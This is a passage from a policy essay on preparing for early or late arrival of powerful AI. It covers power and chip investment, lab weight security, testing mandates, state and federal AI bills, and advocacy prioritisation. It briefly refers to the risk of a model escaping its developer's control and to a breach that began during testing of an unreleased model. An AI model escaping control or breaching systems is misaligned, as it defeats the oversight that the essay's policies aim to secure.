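Much of this investment takes years to produce benefits. New transmission lines in the US take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, so a line proposed when Clark wrote his essay would typically open in 2035. That would help if AI arrives late, but not if it arrives in 2027. Some reforms could work faster. For example, grid operators could connect a power plant or data centre sooner if its owner agrees to cut back when the grid is congested. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large customers of this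 kind.

New chip factories are also slow to build, and who gets the chips may matter more in the short run. Fist and colleagues estimate that the US has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. They attribute the gap to approved sales, smuggling, weak enforcement against foreign chipmakers, and Chinese companies' use of American chips through cloud services.

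More capacity may also make powerful AI arrive sooner, which would make *C* earlier without shortening *B*, the time a government needs to build a safeguard. This is a realistic concern, because the leading companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. Fist and colleagues reply that a bigger lead over China, currently around eight months, would give the US room to slow down and manage the risks. That is true only if the government and the companies choose to use the lead that way. Someone who wants a pause on AI development will think that subsidised data centres do harm in the early world, and a more precise timeline won't resolve that disagreement.

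Investing in data centres can also lead to losses if AI arrives late. A developer that borrows to build one still owes the money if the expected customers don't come, and a utility that has built power lines for the project may pass the cost on to households. Fist and colleagues propose a fund in which data centre developers would pay for the grid connections they need and contribute to an insurance pool, which would protect other customers if a promised data centre never appeared. This is a sensible idea, but it moves the loss from households to developers, and nobody would need the insurance if the investment were no-regret.

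Fist and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which a supermajority of Americans opposed having a data centre in their area. In the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed dozens of projects. New York has paused permits for the largest data centres, and fourteen states are considering moratoriums. Fist and colleagues would let communities opt in to special industrial zones in return for guaranteed benefits such as direct payments or school funding. Some communities would probably accept. The town of Jay, Maine, wanted a data centre project on the site of a closed paper mill, and the state's governor vetoed a moratorium because it didn't exempt that project.

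Quicker permits for power lines come closest to being "no regret", because a country can use the electricity for other things. Public money for buildings and chips that only AI companies want is a bet on how soon AI will pay off and on whether faster progress is good.

### Ordinary lab security

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI developer is a model's weights, the numbers that the developer sets by training it. A thief who has them can run the model without paying to train it and remove its safeguards. Ordinary security includes limits on who can copy the weights, monitoring of internal networks, and checks on staff and suppliers.

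If AI arrives late, these measures still protect trade secrets and customers' data from ordinary criminals. If it arrives early, they could stop a foreign government from stealing a model that can automate AI research. They also preserve a company's option to delay releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous, because the delay achieves much less if somebody has already taken a copy.

Progress has been limited. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for better protection, and the RAND Corporation has written guidelines for the top two of its five security levels. Yet Fist and colleagues write that well-resourced, state-backed hackers can still steal model weights, and that no commercial AI data centre comes close to meeting the highest level. They want the government to build a secure prototype. RAND estimates this would cost $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277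 million to $345 million at the scale of a large business.

Those are small sums for a government or a leading AI company. Security becomes a more serious burden when it takes up researchers' time, for instance because they need permission to look at each other's code or can't use ordinary software tools. In the late world, a company should keep adding measures until the burden of the next one outweighs the theft and disruption it would prevent. Any further measures have to be justified by their value in the early world. That point is probably well above the level of security companies choose by themselves, because other people would suffer much of the harm from a stolen model. It is also well below the extreme regime on Clark's list of regretful actions.

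Even perfect security might protect a lead of only a few months. Chinese developers can also learn from American models by training on their outputs, which is called distillation. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the US lead. So the benefit of protecting weights depends partly on stopping distillation too. But a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, which is another reason security is worth more if AI arrives early.

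### Twenty-three "low-regret" recommendations

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. A month later Fist and colleagues responded with 23 recommendations for preparing for AI that does AI research. They thought the evidence on timing was mixed. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had suggested that full automation could come by 2028, and a simple METR model projected that over 99% of AI research tasks would be automated by 2032. But the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in AI capabilities.

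They therefore set five criteria for any policy adopted now. It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits", even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. It should not disadvantage cautious companies and countries, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

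The criterion about costs and benefits comes closest to Clark's idea, but the "or" makes it weaker. A cheap policy can pass even if it wastes all the money spent on it, and such a policy is low-regret rather than no-regret. The unfavourable case also differs slightly from the late world, because powerful AI could arrive early through research that humans still mostly direct.

The recommendations cover seven areas: transparency about automated research, government expertise, guidelines for managing the risks of that research (including thresholds for "pacing"), technology for verifying agreements, defences against AI-enabled attacks, the US lead over China, and international cooperation. Three of them meet the criteria in very different ways.

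One "no regret" policy is to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new diseases, which would sequence genetic material from wastewater, travellers and patients. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that, in a study of mid-2025 models, AI gave novices no significant help with biology tasks. But natural pandemics are a good enough reason to build the system, so it would clearly be useful whatever happens with AI.

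The proposal for an AI verification consortium is more of a gamble. Its members would develop ways for rival companies or countries to check how the others are using their chips. A power meter might show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one, and inspectors could rerun a small sample of the computations. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. If nobody ever wants an agreement to limit AI research, most of the work will have been unnecessary, though companies might use it to prove that they had left dangerous biological data out of their training. The proposal still qualifies as "no regret" because it is cheap, with prototype hardware costing perhaps tens of millions of dollars.

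The larger CAISI budget is cheap too, but the recommendation goes well beyond testing. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to place staff inside AI companies, fund some of their safety research, and advise on which AI products they may export. CAISI could learn a lot this way, but it would also be investigating companies that it funds and whose exports it helps to restrict. Whether it meets the criterion about misuse therefore depends on who supervises it.

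Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomed the plan. He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator, no brake, and few instruments, and said that proposals like these would supply some of the missing parts. The verification work and the new reporting rules would do that, but the recommendations on electricity and data centres would mostly speed up AI development.

### Radical optionality

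In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a more general strategy, in which governments avoid overregulating AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well if necessary. Their policies include reports to government from frontier developers, whistleblower protection, more model evaluations, better lab security and much better hiring. They call the strategy "radical" because they think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it.

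Several of the proposals would burden companies very little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed but never finalised would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department an email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the state would have needed a new statute to change that threshold. A few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.

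Winter and Bullock base the strategy on four assumptions: that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that it will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the institutions for this take years to build.

They do not defend the ten-year possibility, but most recent forecasts make it easy to accept. Their argument for oversight relies on a comparison with nuclear weapons, which almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy. The comparison is persuasive if transformative AI has similar military uses. Someone who expects it to be more like electricity could reply that existing laws on negligence and product safety will mostly be enough.

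The assumption about lead times is probably correct, but it creates a problem for the strategy. With the three-year lead time from the earlier example, a government that started when the essay appeared in April 2026 would be ready in 2029. That would be too late for powerful AI in 2027, unless the harm was slow to follow. Building capacity seems best suited to powerful AI arriving in the early 2030s. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing.

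They argue for almost unlimited spending without establishing how large the impact would be. They write that a policy with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be justified many times over by a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on such an important transition. Under the earlier break-even rule, *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*), a policy with a 5% chance of success needs a gain more than 19 times its loss. A programme that loses $1 billion when it fails must produce a net gain of over $19 billion when it succeeds. A gain that large is plausible for a policy that even slightly reduces the chance of a global catastrophe, but an advocate has to argue for it in each case.

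Experts and political capital are scarce too, as well as money. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. If a new reporting office hires ten of them, CAISI can't hire the same ten. Political capital also runs out, so a government can't push for every policy as hard as it likes.

### Are these lists too weak?

Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI companies, thinks there is no longer time for a thorough approach. In late 2024 he wrote that the US needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, written in early 2026, he concluded that the country had lost most of 2025. He thinks the best remaining hope is to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that people would have made with slower AI progress and an earlier start. He doesn't claim to know that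 this is possible.

One of his examples is California's SB 53, which required companies to publish a safety policy, but the policy could be "garbage", and nobody outside the company had to check that the company was following it. He also cites government cuts to public health programmes that would help in a pandemic, and a shortage of auditors qualified to examine hundreds of AI companies rigorously. He thinks more auditors might have been ready by late 2026 if states or Congress had created demand for audits sooner. Given the shortage, he wants to concentrate on the biggest risks at the leading companies. He would like someone to check the 70th most capable company, but he isn't sure that even the seventh will be in good order.

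Triage and optionality lead to different uses of the same months. Someone who wants options will build many kinds of capacity, because any of them might prove to be the one that matters. Brundage, who favors triage, would rather get a few protections working at a few companies, even if that means neglecting real problems elsewhere. By his reasoning, the recommendations to protect model weights and check internal models would rank far ahead of others among the 23, such as a prize competition for verification technology.

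Winter and Bullock think their proposals are better on the merits than stricter rules. They argue that people who disagree can still support these proposals, which are more likely to become law, while campaigning for stricter ones. This works as long as that campaign doesn't stop the modest proposals from passing and legislators who pass a modest law are still willing to consider a stricter one.

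Recent experience makes the claim about political realism look optimistic, at least in Congress. More money for CAISI has support from both parties, the president's science adviser and OpenAI, but its regular funding had stayed at $10 million for three years. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise his bill's figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the bill from going above $20 million. If advocates can't get $100 million for a policy that few people publicly oppose, the obstacle isn't a lack of popularity, and a more ambitious request might not do much worse.

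Fist and colleagues defend preparation differently, because they expect that if serious harm occurs and the government has no plan, frightened politicians will turn to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. They describe $84 million as a minimum for CAISI and say that managing a real response would take far more. Neither they nor Winter and Bullock claim that preparation would be enough if powerful AI arrives early. Brundage's argument is still a good reason to rank the 23 items, because an advocate who believes powerful AI is a year or two away should not give them all equal time.

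### What if the government misuses its new capacity?

The opposite worry is that a government with more power over AI will use that power too soon or for bad purposes. In a 2024 essay excerpted in *gpt2 five years on*, Clark wrote that policies focused on risk tend to assign "a huge amount of power" to a regulator. On this view, even building capacity has a downside if AI arrives late, because an agency that finds no emergency may regulate anyway.

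Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that deliberately keeping regulators incompetent is a poor defence against overregulation. They also left wider emergency powers out of their programme because of the dispute in which the Department of War took or threatened action against Anthropic over a contract negotiation. The government appeared to be punishing a company for a lawful position, using the kinds of powers it might urgently need in a real emergency. They argue that being good at evaluating models gives a government much less ability to threaten its citizens than those powers do.

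CAISI's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His replacement resigned after a few months. In August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, which were still secret in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring CAISI more influence and money.

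Fist and colleagues had recommended something similar three months earlier: a direct line from CAISI to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, so that someone powerful would hear the results. But the official can also use that line to give CAISI instructions, and congressional questions have so far offered little protection against this.

On the other hand, the administration didn't need a bigger CAISI to restrict Anthropic's models. It used the export controls it already had, with little regard for the government's own technical experts. Keeping CAISI small didn't reduce the government's power, but it did leave the government less well informed. A better protection would be a law that defines CAISI's duties and requires it to publish its findings, except for real security secrets. Obernolte's bill would define the duties, which might make it harder for a White House to sideline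 the office.

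## What do mandatory testing and extreme lab security cost if AI arrives late?

Clark called mandatory testing "extremely costly" in March 2025 but did not estimate the cost of either testing or extreme lab security. Since then, the US government has set up a voluntary review of new models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed their own work in order to improve security. These steps are milder than the ones Clark described, but they give some idea of what the full versions would cost if AI arrives late.

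### How long would a release have to wait?

Under a testing mandate, a developer has to wait while outsiders test its new model, then fix any serious problems before release. If AI arrives late, most models will presumably pass, and the main loss is that people wait longer for each new model.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), comes closest to setting an official waiting time. Under the order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine a model with advanced cyber capabilities before they release it to other "trusted partners". A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. These numbers came out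 of bargaining, so they probably reflect what companies would tolerate more than how long good testing takes.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new model is worth $10 billion a year more to its users than its predecessor, and companies release four such models a year. A 30-day wait then costs users about $0.8 billion per model, or $33 billion over a decade. By the earlier break-even rule, someone who gives the early world a 20% chance should support the mandate if its net gain in that world is more than four times this ten-year cost, or about $130 billion. Cutting the chance of a $15 trillion disaster by one percentage point would be worth $150 billion. With a 90-day wait, the required gain rises to about $400 billion, and a one-point reduction is no longer enough.

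The true loss could well be smaller. Developers already test their models before release, and outside testers can often work at the same time. Models also improve more slowly if AI arrives late, almost by definition, so people lose less by waiting a month for the next one. "Extremely costly" seems too strong for a 30-day review, unless the testing hardly reduces the risk.

A mandatory wait slows progress more if it also delays work on the next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that help to build their successors in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026). Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If a company produces a new generation every eight months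 and can't start on the next one during the wait, it will produce 11 or 12 generations in a decade instead of 15.

That is close to a worst case, though. If AI is still far from being able to build its successor, researchers lose little by doing without the newest model for a couple of months. The rule slows development most when AI is doing most of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks a slowdown is most necessary.

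### Who else would pay?

Few companies would have to comply with mandatory testing. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of it.

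A common objection to regulation is that it protects large firms from small ones. Thresholds like these exempt start-ups, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion.

Mandatory testing would also hurt customers. The lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day window could delay new capabilities for businesses that depend on frontier models. Under the order, the government and developers also choose which partners get early access. They are more likely to choose a big bank than a small software company, so a review could give large customers a head start even if no small developer has to comply.

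The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, produced a much larger estimate. He calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and he was estimating the effect of state AI laws in general, so his figure is little help in estimating the cost of requiring a few very large developers to test their models.

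The harm from government discretion is harder to estimate. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using classified tests and thresholds. The programme is voluntary, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A mandatory programme would give them more to threaten companies with.

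But export controls kept two of Anthropic's models offline from 12 June until 1 July even without a mandate, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed an order with a clause that barred using it to create a mandatory licensing scheme. Anthropic later took a draft bill to Congress under which only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension and only a federal judge in Washington could order one. A mandate written this way could leave the government with less discretion than it has now.

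Testing can also make security worse, because each extra copy of a model's weights is another that could be stolen. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy, which could have demanded a developer's code, training data and model weights, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's framework is meant to limit this risk by requiring evaluators to protect any access that a thief could misuse.

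### What has stricter security cost so far?

Extreme lab security means isolating the computers that hold the most valuable models, restricting what staff can see and install, and watching for theft by insiders.

Anthropic's recent changes are the best available example. The company delayed pretraining its next frontier model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and is gradually replacing other companies' software with its own. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are moving too.

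Anthropic can easily afford the salaries. At $1 million a year each, another invented figure, 150 engineers would cost $150 million a year, and the company had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares. Amodei was more concerned about time. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise describes a September pause for safety and security work on its most capable models as having "a real competitive cost".

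A delay's effect on a developer's competitive position differs from its effect on society. If Anthropic falls six weeks behind OpenAI, its customers can buy from OpenAI instead, and society loses very little. If the law imposed the same delay on every American developer, none of them would fall behind the others, but all their customers would have to wait. The delay would also use up about a sixth of an eight-month lead over China.

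Six weeks is an imperfect measure of the delay caused by security, because Anthropic also wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, and it kept running smaller experiments. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company can check the original schedule. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus about a delay of more than a month to protect model weights. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so some delay probably did happen.

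Clark was mainly worried about permanent friction, and a single delay is not much evidence about that. Suppose strict security made researchers 5% less productive. Over ten years they would lose six months of work, more than four times Anthropic's delay. It's also too early to tell whether companies will relax their rules once staff get tired of them, as Clark feared. If they do, a government that imposed extreme security too soon could find it harder to get when it mattered.

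### Did SB 1047 show that strict bills backfire?

Clark's example of blowback was the fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, assess before release whether it could cause a disaster, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon.

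OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, along with several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Critics thought it would make developers liable for what other people did with their models, discourage them from publishing model weights and drive companies out of the state. Anthropic asked for amendments, then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins.

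Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. So his stated objection was partly that the bill covered too little. The bill didn't require outsiders to test a model before its release, so it is an imperfect guide to how people would react to a law that did.

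A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic (2025) cited the lessons of SB 1047 and the recommendations of a working group of academics and industry experts that Newsom had assembled. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

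If California would otherwise have passed something like SB 53 in 2024, the attempt at a stronger law delayed it by a year. But it's not clear that a disclosure law would have passed then, and the fight over SB 1047 probably helped to produce one, since it led to the working group. Stricter requirements were set back further. Outside audits will begin in Illinois two years later than SB 1047 would have required them in California, and none of the three state laws requires the kind of testing before release that Clark had in mind. In this one case, an ambitious bill seems to have helped modest laws pass, while its strictest parts were delayed by years.

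### The campaign against state laws

The technology industry and the Trump administration have also tried to override state AI laws altogether, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

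This opposition doesn't seem to be mainly a backlash against alarming warnings or bills like SB 1047, because a modest bill met it too. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so the bill doesn't seem to have hurt him with his own party's voters.

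Companies also have reasons to want a single set of rules that don't depend on warnings of catastrophe. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argued at a panel in December that conflicting state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The wish to pre-empt state AI laws has given supporters of mandatory audits something to bargain with. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support such a bill before Lori Trahan agreed, partly because of the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. They produced a draft in June and the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, the act combined audits of large developers with a ban on new state obligations in the same areas. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep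 stricter laws. Safety advocates will prefer that, but it gives the industry less reason to accept the audits.

### How a "regretful" policy became a mainstream demand

Mandatory testing was already less marginal than Clark's list suggested. According to the law firm Linklaters, President Biden imposed some testing and reporting requirements on AI developers in October 2023, and Trump revoked them in January 2025. At a conference in San Francisco in November 2024, four months before Clark's essay, Amodei said testing should be mandatory, though he wanted governments to be careful about how they required it.

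By the spring of 2026 the administration was willing to ask for access to models but not to demand it. Trump refused to sign the first version of his order on 21 May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to PBS, he told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed twelve days later had the shorter review period.

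The companies soon asked for more than Trump had offered. That week OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that included required evaluations for severe risks. Khan (2026) examined it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. On 10 June, two days before Anthropic's own models went offline, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that frontier models, like aeroplanes, should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should be able to block or reverse their release if they failed. Anthropic's framework, published alongside it, leaves open how the government would do this. It offers several possible limits on that power, such as making the agency go to court or allowing it to act only on listed violations.

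The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July. It would let the government license organisations to assess AI companies, and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). In September, Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Six companies then signed a White House accord on safety practices, but their commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

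Anthropic's draft bill became public in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That list left out automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June framework. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei wanted, in his November essay, federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed.

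The November outline goes further than the draft bill because it would let the government stop a company from training a model, as well as from releasing it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report from Greece, says this power would apply when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Status in early December 2026 |
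|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | Nobody | Review is voluntary | Signed |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a significant risk of catastrophe | Policy proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House; revised text not yet public |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Draft, not introduced |
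| Amodei's outline (November) | The government | Capabilities past set limits without matching safeguards | Outline only |

None of this is law. Senators from both parties have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors into AI companies, but Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules, according to a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If every member voted, they would still need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

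Still, mandatory testing, which Clark once put among the "more extreme" actions, has become the moderate position. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders now want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and legal liability but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

### Was the earlier caution right?

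Amodei gave two reasons for having concentrated on transparency until 2026. Most policymakers and companies wouldn't accept anything stronger, and in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might therefore have created a lot of pointless work while missing the greatest dangers. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. A company that fixes its requirements in advance, he wrote, is likely to find that 95% of its compliance effort goes to requirements that matter very little. By June 2026 he thought that the risks were "clearly here" and that binding rules could target them.

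A bill since introduced in Congress shows how hard such rules are to write. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers systems that companies offer to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the bill as written might not apply to the incident that prompted it. A law written in 2024 would probably have had worse gaps.

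But a government didn't need to know all this to require some outside testing. SB 1047 named biological weapons and cyberattacks in 2024, and both are on Anthropic's list in 2026. Lawmakers could have written a broad testing requirement and let an agency set and revise the details. Even an imperfect requirement would have created some demand for auditors, who, as Brundage pointed out, are now in short supply.

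How much the delay matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. With the three-year lead time used earlier, a law passed in 2025 would have produced a working system in 2028, and one passed in 2027 will produce it in 2030. Neither system would be ready if powerful AI arrived in 2027, and both would be ready years ahead if it arrived late. The lost time matters most if powerful AI arrives in about 2028 or 2029.

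Amodei's caution about detailed rules therefore seems fairly well justified, but his account is a less convincing reason for not pressing harder for a simple testing requirement, especially since he had publicly favoured one in November 2024. He wrote in June that recent government action was "at least a year out of step" with AI. Advocates are responsible for only part of that gap, since a president who wouldn't accept a voluntary 90-day review in 2026 is unlikely to have signed a mandatory one in 2025.

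### Was fear of regret an excuse?

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, attacked Clark's essay soon after it appeared. He wrote that Amodei was talking about a 10% to 25% chance of a disaster that could kill everyone, while Clark was worrying that security and testing would be annoying and slow technological progress. Samin conceded that the worry was "not invalid in isolation". But he thought a company founded on the idea of not fuelling a race should be making sure policymakers understood the danger, and that it was arguing against regulation instead.

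Another reader replied by posting the part of the essay that Samin had left out, including Clark's doubts about the no-regret list. The reader argued that, in context, Clark seemed to be telling himself to take regretful actions more seriously.

The reply is right about what Clark wrote, but Samin's complaint is more persuasive as a prediction of how Anthropic would use its influence over the following year. An advocate can take the regretful option seriously for a long time without asking anyone to adopt it. By Amodei's account, the company spent 2025 supporting transparency laws, and it didn't publish a proposal for binding tests until fifteen months after Clark asked whether they might be necessary.

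Since June 2026 it has been harder to accuse Anthropic of opposing regulation, though some of its critics want tougher rules than it does. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, called the October draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a nearly finished Senate bill on hold. This would count against Samin if Anthropic was holding out for a stronger bill, but if it wanted a weaker one, he would have a much better case than he had in March 2025.

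## How much should advocates weight an early arrival?

Advocates should weight each possible timeline by its probability multiplied by the difference their work would make in it, which people who write about AI strategy often call "leverage". An advocate who gives early arrival a 30% chance therefore need not give it 30% of their effort.

Suppose that a month of work does three times as much good in the early world as in the late one. The early world then scores 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the late world scores 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the early world has 0.9 / 1.6, or about 56%, of the total weight. More generally, if *p* is the probability of the early world and *k* is how many times as effective the work is there, the early world's weight is

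*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

If the work were only a third as effective in the early world, its weight would be 12.5%. So advocates who agree on the 30% can still give the early world anywhere from an eighth to more than half of the weight.

How much time an advocate should give the early world depends on both its weight and how quickly returns diminish. If every month of work did as much good as the one before, an advocate should spend all their time on whichever world had more than half the weight. But the first months usually achieve the most, which favours a split. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, the best split matches the weights, so the early world should get 56%. If the good done grows with the square root of effort, the early world should get 62%.

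The break-even rule for a single policy already includes leverage, because the gain *G* measures what the policy achieves in the early world. Advocates who use that rule shouldn't also inflate the probability of an early arrival, since that would count leverage twice.

### Why short timelines might deserve extra weight

One reason to give an early arrival extra weight is that fewer people would have worked on the risks by then. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, only the people already working on its risks, and a few late recruits, will have had a chance to do anything about them. By 2035 there would probably be far more researchers, officials and money, so one extra advocate would matter less.

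Mistakes are also harder to correct if timelines are short. Advocates who prepare for 2027 and turn out to be wrong can spend 2028 on something else, but those who prepare for 2035 may get no second attempt if advanced AI arrives sooner. This seems to imply that people should do the urgent work now and leave work suited to long timelines until they know that timelines are long.

This is a good argument for work that someone could do equally well in 2030, such as drafting a statute, but it is much weaker for work that grows over time. A training programme that would grow by 20% a year, for example, will be about 42% smaller at any later date if it starts three years late. International agreements may also need many steps that have to happen one after another.

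Some people add that most of the danger lies in the early world. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% there and 3% in the late world, then with a 30% chance of early arrival, about 74% of the total risk comes from the early world. But advocates can't necessarily reduce a risk just because it is high. Effort probably does the most good where the outcome is in doubt, so someone who thinks the early world is almost certainly lost may reasonably work on the late world instead. Extreme pessimists and extreme optimists could both reach unexpected conclusions about which world to work on.

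### Why longer timelines might offer more

The main reply is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note that compares three dates for fully automated AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. That milestone is narrower than the arrival of powerful AI, though it might quickly lead to powerful AI.

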